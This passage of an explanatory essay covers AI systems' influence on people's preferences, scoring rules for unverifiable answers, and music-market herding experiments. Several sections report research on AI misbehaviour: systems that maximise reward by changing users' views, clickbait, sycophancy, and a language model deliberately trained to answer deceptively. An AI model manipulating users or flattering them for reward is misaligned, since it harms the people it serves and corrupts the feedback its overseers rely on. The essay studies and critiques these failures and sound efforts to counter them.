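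Myopic reward keeps the current judge but counts only the next step, so the AI gains nothing by making Bob easier to please later. It still fails when influence increases reward immediately. With clickbait, for example, a user enjoys the misleading headline now and trusts the site less later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. YouTube once chose each video by the expected length of the whole viewing session. Such a system picks the video with the highest estimate each time, without planning ahead. But Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its estimates are good enough, it converges on the same policy as long-range planning.

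Final reward uses the person at the end, θ_H, to score every step:

Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The usual argument for scoring an AI's actions by a person's final preferences is that people judge best in hindsight. In Bob's case, this objective favors influencing him even when the AI plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob gives the act that converted him a score of 100, while the original Bob would have given 10 to being left alone. In Derek's case, the best policy is to push him to write until the last step and then stop, apparently because his ambition then returns in time for him to approve of everything the AI did. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a response after reading it, and they suggest this could help explain sycophancy.

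The obvious remedy is to let the person at the start judge everything:

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This rule protects original Bob, but it can lock in whatever view a person starts with. If Bob starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses the belief by chance, whatever he then wants. Periodically asking Bob afresh might not help, because a Bob who still believes will ask to stay a believer. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the AI leaves people as they were. Ambitious Derek's judgment favours making him a poet, so the AI turns him into someone who dislikes his life and would score it at −10 per step.

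Two of the objectives depend on how the person would have changed without the AI. The natural shifts reward gives each possible judge a weight equal to the probability that the person would have become that judge by step t if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growing up, but Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so the AI still makes him a poet. The constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that changes how θ evolves. That rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a tutor or a therapist. In most of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

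Under privileged reward, the designer picks one cognitive state θ* and uses it to evaluate everything. This works if the designer picks well. Proposals to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster are examples of this approach.

The last objective, ParetoUD, requires unanimity. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

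EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. It does well in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor would become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but all three Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. With Bob it permits nothing, because original Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory. A rule like this would probably have blocked many changes that people now count as moral progress, since for most of them there was someone whose earlier self would have objected.

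Doing nothing for Bob seems right, and the paralysis is a problem only where there is something good to do. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to show why no formula can tell those situations apart. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone, while energised Diana gives +100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. These numbers and the effects of the AI's actions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only these numbers and effects has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant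 for a system that deals with millions of situations.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Bob's table appears to support limiting how far ahead an AI plans. Some researchers recommend short planning horizons to avoid manipulation, while others have found that longer ones can help. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost in bringing it about. This second effect has been proved for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, real-time reward always favours influence once the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in making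 the change is fixed while the gain grows with every further step.

But a longer horizon can also account for later losses that a short one misses. Clickbait increases reward over one step but reduces it over several, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also reward the system for building up addictive habits, which take longer to form.

The effects can combine so that influence brings more total reward than leaving the person alone only at middling horizons. In one example, leaving the person alone brings a reward of 1 per step. Influence brings −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. After five steps, influence has a total of 4, against 5 for leaving the person alone. It is ahead by 10 to 6 after six steps and by 19 to 15 after fifteen, but behind by 15 to 16 after sixteen. A developer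 who tested this system at horizons of four and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence brings more reward at every odd horizon but no even one, though they don't expect to meet anything like it in practice.

### Forecasts that match results they caused

Bob's approval is worthless as feedback because the AI produced it. Forecasts can have a similar problem even when they are checked against facts. A model can look optimal on the data its own deployment generated, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, called this condition performative stability. With D(m) again the population that a model m produces, m is stable if

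Risk(m, D(m)) ≤ Risk(m′, D(m)) for every m′

Retraining such a model changes nothing.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The housing town makes this easier to follow. Suppose a website forecasts a 0.5 + m chance that a renter supports the new flats and a 0.5 − m chance that a homeowner does. Residents read the forecasts and move slightly toward their own group, so the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2m for a renter and 0.3 − 0.2m for a homeowner.

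If the website publishes a forecast of 50% for both groups, 70% of renters support the plan. The website is retrained on this result and publishes 70% for renters, and their support rises to 74%. It then publishes 74%, and support rises to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the result exactly. Each round of retraining looked like learning, but the forecast itself added 5 of the 75 points, and it lowered homeowners' support by 5 points in the same way. The town couldn't detect this from the polls alone. It would also need data from some renters who hadn't seen the forecasts.

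Retraining doesn't always settle, but it is guaranteed to if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the population changes little enough in response to changes in the model. In the town, each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap.

The stable forecast doesn't have the lowest possible error. If the website published 83% for renters, about 77% would support the plan. The forecast would be wrong by more than 6 points, but its average squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable, accurate forecast of 75%. The error is lower because the exaggeration pushes renters closer to agreeing with each other, which makes their opinions easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, develop methods for minimising this error directly instead of settling for a stable model. If the forecasts are about people's opinions, minimising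 this error may mean changing those opinions.

In an extreme case from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, an event's true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, unless the forecast is almost exactly 50%. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and very slightly above it can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, gives an error of only 0.01, because the outcome then nearly always matches the forecast. The error is the same whether the forecaster makes the event almost certain or almost impossible, so a company with enough reach could choose between them for other reasons. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that firms with such power can steer populations toward whatever is more profitable.

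### What the models prove and what they assume

Carroll and colleagues show by example that each of the eight objectives either causes influence that seems objectionable in at least one case or is too cautious to be useful. The examples are enough to refute the claim that one of these objectives is safe everywhere, but they don't show how often the failures would occur with real users, or whether a ninth objective would do better. They conclude only that there may be no straightforward solution. They also prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward function. So the difficulty is in choosing the objective, and better optimisation won't remove it.

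Carroll and colleagues say that assuming the designer knows everyone's reward functions makes this conclusion stronger, because real designers know less and face the same choice. But reward functions learned from people may not represent values at all. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that learned reward functions mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. They give a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to very bad results. A resident of the town might rate the flats badly only because she believes they will raise her rent. If a chatbot corrects that belief, θ changes, just as it would if the chatbot made her care less about quiet. The basic model doesn't distinguish these two changes, which is a weakness for judging AI influence because the change in belief can be checked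 against what happens to rents.

Real-time reward also assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale. Suppose converted Bob felt the same about every choice as he does now but used smaller numbers, +10 and −10. Constant influence would then total −100 + 10(H − 1), which is 110 less than leaving him alone at every horizon, so real-time reward would never favor it. We could not tell from Bob's choices which scale is right. Letting each Bob set his own numbers makes the problem worse, since original Bob could exaggerate his dislike to prevent the conversion and converted Bob could exaggerate in reply, without end. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it only compares scores from the same version of Bob.

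The model's most important assumption is that what would happen without the AI is known. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how θ evolves under the AI's policy and how it would evolve under π_noop, the policy of doing nothing. Three of the eight objectives use that baseline. In the clickbait example, they treat ordinary popular news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot that answers a question about abortion, doing nothing could mean refusing to answer, sending the user to a search engine, or leaving her to ask a friend. Each would leave her somewhat different a year later.

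Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, researchers still have to observe it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, calls this the central methodological challenge for empirical work on feedback loops between prices and events. To measure how much a market's price affects an election, researchers have to separate its effect from that of other news reaching voters. They would need events that moved the price for unrelated reasons, or statistical methods that the field doesn't yet have. The problem will get harder for AI as the number of people it hasn't reached shrinks.

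There is also no particular reason to assume that events would go well without AI. Left alone, the men in Riyadh would presumably have kept underestimating their neighbours' support for women working.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model and object that ParetoUD leads to inaction, because doing nothing always satisfies it. This is slightly unfair, because although doing nothing always passes the unanimity test, Taylor's case shows that the rule rejects it when every version of the person would prefer something else. They are probably right that such cases are rare in practice.

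In their own proposal, they accept that AI will change people and try to limit how it does so. They separate beliefs from preferences, and divide preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. The AI may improve a person's estimated well-being only within constraints, one of which is that its influence must not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences. This constraint applies to factual mistakes, not moral disagreements, so it can be tested wherever reliable evidence exists. It is probably the most useful part of the proposal.

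Another constraint limits the amount of influence. Let π₀ be a baseline policy and d a measure of distance between preferences. The influence at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

which is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and with the baseline. The total over all steps must stay below a budget B, and each Δ(t) below a maximum δ. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For an AI tutor it could be a human tutor, which is easier to observe than a world without tutoring and probably a fairer comparison.

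As written, the formula compares averages, so it could miss some influence. If an AI's conversations were equally likely to move people 20 points left or right on a political scale, the expected change would be zero, even though everybody had moved. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes would fix this. Choosing B and δ is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave that open, along with the choice of baseline.

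They also require that the person, looking back from the end, doesn't regret what happened. Converted Bob would pass this test easily, just as he did under final reward, though the rule against factual error should still protect him if the conspiracy theories are false. An AI that changed only what someone values, without misleading him about any facts, would satisfy that rule too. The main remaining obstacle would be the limit on influence, and a slow enough change might stay within it.

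Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. By that measure, a chatbot that talks a gambler out of gambling uses as much of its budget as one that talks him back into it.

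## Scoring answers that nobody can verify

Carroll and colleagues assumed that an AI's designer knows what each person wants. In practice someone has to ask, and people may not answer honestly. Original Bob, for example, had a reason to exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories. If a later fact will settle the question, as with a weather forecast, the person asking can reward accuracy. Economists and psychologists have found ways to reward honest answers even without such a fact, by scoring each person's answer against other people's. These methods could even work for questions about values, which may have no ground truth.

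### Peer prediction

The obvious scheme, paying people for agreeing with each other, discourages anyone with an unusual experience from reporting it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller with an excellent record. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if she is paid for agreeing with that buyer, she will hide her own bad one.

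Their alternative, peer prediction, pays a buyer according to how well her report predicts another buyer's. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good products please 85% of buyers and poor ones 45%. The chance that the next buyer is pleased is then 71% if the first buyer is pleased and 54% if she is not. She reports only whether she was pleased. The organiser converts her report into the matching forecast, then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next buyer's actual report.

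A displeased buyer who reports honestly expects a payment of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she claims to be pleased, she expects 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. (The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.) She earns more by being honest, even though claiming to be pleased would match the next buyer's report more often. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium: each person does best by being honest if everyone else is.

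However, the organiser has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% in advance. A shop could estimate these from past reviews, but a council asking a new question about values would have nothing to estimate them from.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that doesn't need this knowledge, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who gives answer k receives

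log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, yⱼ is her prediction of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive weight. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when her answer is more common than predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

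The method works because a person's opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose the council in the housing town asks in January whether room for newcomers matters more than quiet streets. Residents all know that the share who put newcomers first is either 20% or 40%, and they think the two are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a resident who puts newcomers first gives the higher figure a probability of two-thirds and predicts a share of 33%. A resident who puts quiet first predicts 29%.

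If the true share is 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 30%, so the information score is ln(0.40/0.304) = +0.27 for "newcomers" and −0.15 for "quiet". If the true share is 20%, the scores are −0.39 and +0.13. A resident who puts newcomers first thinks the 40% case is twice as likely as the 20% case, so she expects about +0.05 from answering honestly and about −0.06 from answering "quiet". Residents who put quiet first also expect a higher score from answering honestly.

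Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions are an equilibrium in a large enough population. His proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, that each person's opinion is like an independent draw from the true distribution, that people with different opinions draw different conclusions about everyone else, and that people try to maximise their expected score. No other equilibrium has a higher average information score, and if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, they all score zero. But Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that on a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all state the opposite of what they think scores as high as an honest group.

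The theorem is about sincerity. It guarantees nothing about whether sincere opinions are correct.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same comparison to look for correct answers. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and the rule correctly chose "no".

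They also prove that votes and stated confidence aren't enough to do this, even with ideal respondents. In their example, two-thirds of people vote yes on each of two questions, and both times yes voters are 67% confident and no voters are 83% confident. But the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The responses differ only in how people predict others will vote. On average, they expect 81% to vote yes on the first question and 42% on the second.

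The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote on 490 test items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

The art study shows how the rule corrects for an assumption that everyone shares. Most artworks are cheap, so people tend to guess low when they don't recognise one. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. The researchers could look up these prices, so the study doesn't show that the rule can identify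 good art.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule chooses the best answer given the available evidence when respondents are ideal. They add that this answer may still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

### Markets that settle themselves

A normal prediction market pays out once the event is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one for questions that may never be settled, such as what effect a policy had. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee. Each of the others is paid for improving on the previous forecast, with the final forecast r standing in for the truth:

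r log(qₜ / qₜ₋₁) + (1 − r) log((1 − qₜ) / (1 − qₜ₋₁))

where qₜ is the trader's forecast and qₜ₋₁ the one before it. A trader who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the final forecast is 70%, and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. The final trader is a reasonable stand-in because she has seen what everybody before her thought. Honest forecasting is again an equilibrium if traders share a common prior and their private information is independent given the true answer.

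Traders would lose that independence if they relied on the same chatbot. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and ten traders each have a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. If all ten clues point to yes, the market should end above 99.9%. If the traders all asked one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, and it said yes, the market should end at only 70%. But traders who assume the others have separate sources would push it above 99.9%, and the payment rule would reward them for doing so.

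There is little evidence yet on how well these markets work with real traders. Srinivasan and colleagues describe empirical results for this family of mechanisms as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, compares a self-resolving market to a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the researchers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. Those prices predicted 75% of the results correctly, but according to the review this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid on the actual results.

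The model also assumes that there is a true answer, even if nobody will ever observe it. The question of whether newcomers matter more than quiet may not have a true answer.

### The town after the chatbot

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't need a true answer, so the council can use it again in June. Suppose 40% of residents put newcomers first in January, and by June the chatbot has persuaded another 40% to do so. Residents know roughly how much influence it has had, so they now think the share is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and each guesses which from her current opinion alone. These are January's figures with the two answers swapped, so the scores swap too.

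| What the resident thinks | What she answers | Expected information score, January | Expected information score, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers first | Newcomers | +0.054 | +0.010 |
| Newcomers first | Quiet | −0.055 | −0.104 |
| Quiet first | Quiet | +0.010 | +0.054 |
| Quiet first | Newcomers | −0.104 | −0.055 |

In both months, every resident scores higher by answering honestly. The prediction score doesn't change this, because in a large population it doesn't depend on which answer a resident gives. The council therefore has as much reason in June as in January to believe that residents are answering honestly.

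But the scores depend only on the answers and predictions. In a second town, 80% of residents might put newcomers first because they have lived beside newcomers for years and liked them. If that town's residents gave the same answers and predictions as the first town's, they would get the same scores. The council couldn't tell from the scores which town it was in, even with larger payments or more respondents.

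The results are worse if residents haven't noticed the chatbot's influence. They would still predict that about a third of people put newcomers first, when 80% now do. The information score for "newcomers" would then be +0.91, up from +0.27 in January. Residents would still have answered honestly, because each would expect honesty to earn the highest score. If the January share had been 20%, the surprisingly popular answer would have been "quiet" in January and "newcomers" in June. Under that rule, the chatbot's influence would in effect have counted as evidence that newcomers matter more.

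### Language models as respondents

Developers could use these methods to train AI systems on questions whose answers they can't check. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They gave a small language model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and each time predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The researchers then scored the 64 responses against each other and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones, without ever telling it the correct answers.

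On test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers worked about as well with roughly an eightieth of the computation. The method was less effective on four other small models, only one of which showed a clear reduction on these questions. Sycophancy rose early in four of the five training runs that used variants of this score. The theory predicts this, because answers that follow the user look surprisingly common until the predictions catch up, as in the town. But each variant was run only once, so the rise could be chance.

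The score helps a model report what it believes more consistently. As Mytsyk and colleagues note, this may not be the correct answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, rewarding a model's answer according to how much it helps another model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then used peer prediction to recover most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert was about sixty times smaller than the model it helped to correct. A small model asked to judge the answers directly did much worse.

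The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied greatly by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less in scientific subjects. The method therefore seems weakest on the subjects closest to questions of culture and value. In one test with four models, it gave deceptive answers higher scores than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive, although a smaller expert sometimes did better.

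In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and Han (2025) apply a related score without retraining the models. One model writes answers, several others built on different base models judge them, and the judges score higher when their verdicts carry information about each other's. Chen and colleagues prove that the judges' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium. Like Prelec's theorem, this result concerns whether the judges report what they believe.

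### When everyone makes the same mistake

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule and four other ways of combining answers on five open-weight language models. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, reversing the rule to choose the answer that was less popular than predicted gave the right answer 80% of the time. The sample is small, and the reversed rule did no better than chance elsewhere, so it isn't a usable method either. The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority who know the answer and expect the majority to get it wrong, and these models rarely included such a minority.

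The models also tended to make the same mistakes. In a set of mathematics problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. Shared knowledge can't be the only cause, because some pairs of models agreed well above chance even when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D.

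*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

It isn't clear how much using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

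Combining models does work in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that on reasoning problems, agreement among different families of models picked out correct answers better than a single model checking its own candidate answers. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) beat majority vote in all its tests by using information about how different models' answers correlate. These results are compatible with the failures because models share only some of their errors. Agreement is good evidence when models give the same right answers but different wrong ones.

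People have the same problem to some degree. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found that crowds do worse when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become related.

These methods can therefore replace verification only where people's errors aren't shared, or where enough people have escaped a common error and know that others haven't. Suppose the chatbot tells the town that the local school has room when it is full. If 80% of residents believe this and expect 95% to agree, while the other 20% have seen the waiting list and expect 80% to be fooled, the average prediction is 92%. Only 80% say the school has room, so the surprisingly popular answer is that it's full, which is correct. It is much less clear what evidence would correspond to the waiting list if the question were whether newcomers matter more than quiet, since the minority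 may simply have different priorities. And if nobody in town has seen the list, everyone will say the school has room and predict that everyone else will too. They will all score zero, as they would if the school did have room.

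## Experiments on whether taste recovers after manipulation

Mistakes about music may be easier to correct than the town's mistake about its school, because anyone can play a song and find out whether they like it. A false chart can mislead people about which songs are popular, but if they keep downloading the ones they enjoy, the chart should gradually become accurate, as long as it doesn't also change what they enjoy. We can't tell from history whether a chart changes taste, because each culture happens once and nobody knows which songs would have been hits if other people had heard them first, but in an experiment researchers can start the same small culture several times.

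### The same 48 songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment on a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands. Participants' own reports of which bands they knew were less reliable, since 14% claimed to have heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented.

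The site randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, so each world was a separate record of how popular the same songs became among similar people.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. This measure is quite different from artistic merit, and Salganik and colleagues say it reflects both the song and participants' existing tastes. But the download counts in the eight worlds couldn't affect it, so it is an independent standard for judging the results there.

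To measure how far a song's success varied, they averaged the difference in its market share over all pairs of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

where mᵢⱼ is song i's share of the downloads in world j. A song with 1%, 2% and 6% of downloads in three worlds would score (1 + 4 + 5) / 3, or about 3.3 percentage points. Some variation happens by chance even when people choose alone, so the researchers also split the independent group randomly in two, a thousand times over, and compared the halves. The worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did.

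The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random order. The second time, each world listed its most downloaded songs first, which made the counts harder to ignore. In both runs, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in all eight worlds than in the independent group. They were more concentrated in the second run than in the first, and the worlds differed more from each other. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

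Stronger influence made the participants in each world appear to agree more about which songs were good, but made it harder to predict which songs they would agree on. Someone who saw only one world would probably take its hits as proof of shared taste. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with another 2,930 participants, whose backgrounds and preferences were quite different.

### An upside-down chart

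In those experiments, some songs got an early lead by luck, without anyone trying to mislead people. But people have long faked popularity. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) cites claques, who are paid to applaud or heckle at the theatre, and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with fake bids.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, faked songs' popularity in a music market with 12,207 participants. They let two worlds run normally for a while, then reversed the download counts, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw the false counts plus any real downloads made since.

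For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The overall ranking did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. The false chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, offer a likely explanation for the fall in downloads. They reanalysed data from the original Music Lab and modelled each participant as making two decisions: which songs to try, and whether to download a song after trying it. Other people's choices affected only the first decision. If the same was true in 2008, the inverted chart led people to try the songs near the top, many of which they disliked, so they downloaded less music even though their taste had not changed.

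The fall in downloads is useful outcome feedback because a company could notice it without judging which songs are good. But the company would need a second site with an accurate chart for comparison, and the fall would disappear if the false chart also led people to like the songs it promoted.

### When a crowd corrects itself

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that the inverted worlds were still recovering when the experiment ended. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the false chart favoured the song that the independent group liked less, and in all 20 that song's lead shrank as the experiment went on. Among the second half of participants, the song ranked top before the swap beat the song ranked bottom by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with Salganik and Watts's findings, because a song can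 gain many downloads from a false ranking while its lead shrinks.

More generally, he considers a choice between A and B in which most people would choose B if left alone, but A has a large false lead. A can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing A is at least as high as A's share so far. In his example, 15% of people would choose A on their own, and the display shows a 95% share for A. If people give equal weight to their own taste and the displayed share, 55% choose A. That lowers the share the next people see, so even fewer of them choose A.

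This can be written as

P = (1 − w)q + wp

where P is the next person's chance of choosing A, q is the share who would choose A alone, p is A's share so far, and w is the weight people give the crowd. Whenever w is below 1, p falls toward q, however big the false lead was. But it may fall very slowly, because each new choice is added to a growing total. Suppose the display starts with 100 choices, 95 of them for A, and q is 15%. With w at 0.5, A loses its majority after about 520 choices in all. With w at 0.9, it takes about 390,000. A crowd that always corrects itself in theory could stay wrong for years.

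In the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed, people gave the crowd much less weight than that. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. People agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one earlier person had given the right answer. In a wine tasting, people saw four fake ratings that put a wine spiked with vinegar above the same wine without it. Only 17% agreed with the ratings.

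Van de Rijt also split each world's downloads in the 2006 Music Lab data into an earlier and a later half, and calculated how closely each half's ranking of the songs matched the ranking by quality. The last column shows how closely the ranking from a sample of the same size from the independent group matched it, which is roughly the best a world could do.

| Run of the experiment | Earlier half, average of eight worlds | Later half, average of eight worlds | Independent sample, later half |
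|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most downloaded songs first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The first run had almost fully recovered by the end. The second was further from full recovery, and in one of its worlds the match fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In that world, the song that led in every other world trailed a less appealing one throughout. Van de Rijt says it is impossible to tell whether this was chance.

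None of these experiments lasted long enough to show where the crowd would settle, so he ran one that did. He recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices, each between two options, such as two wallpapers or two film stars running for president. A control group saw no counts of earlier choices, and between 31% and 41% of them chose the less popular option, A. Another group saw counts that started with a false lead of about 93% for A. The first hundred people in that group chose A about half the time, which implies that they gave the crowd's choices roughly a quarter of the weight in their decisions. In all seven cases the false lead disappeared and B ended up with a stable majority.

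### When the better option never comes up

In another condition, van de Rijt also limited what people could see. Before each new choice, the computer picked two earlier choices at random. If one was for A and the other for B, a participant chose between A and B. If both were for the same option, the computer recorded that option as the new choice without asking a participant, then drew again.

| Choice | Chose A, no counts | Chose A, false lead shown | Chose A, false lead and limited options |
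|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Election | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Green ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

In the last two cases, A's false lead became permanent. The arithmetic shows why 50% is the threshold. If A's share so far is p, both earlier choices are for A with probability p², and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If a fraction c of the people who get a real choice pick A, the chance that the next recorded choice is A is

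P = p² + 2p(1 − p)c

This is at least p exactly when c is at least one half. With a 93% lead, the two earlier choices differ only 13% of the time, and the computer makes the choice itself the rest of the time. So even for the houseware, where 42% of participants chose A, the next recorded choice would be A about 92% of the time. The lead would shrink far more slowly than it did when everyone could see both options.

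About 550 people took part in this condition, and each question had only one run, so the evidence about which kinds of choice lock in is limited. The mechanism is still convincing, and it fits Krumme and colleagues' finding that influence affected what people tried. Van de Rijt concludes that when a culture gets stuck on something inferior, it is usually because people seldom come across the alternatives. A chatbot that answers a request for a good novel with a single title is closer to the restricted condition than to a chart of 48 songs, where listeners could always scroll down.

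### Paintings people see often

Repetition might also change taste directly through the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. If this effect were strong enough, whoever controlled what people saw could make them like anything.

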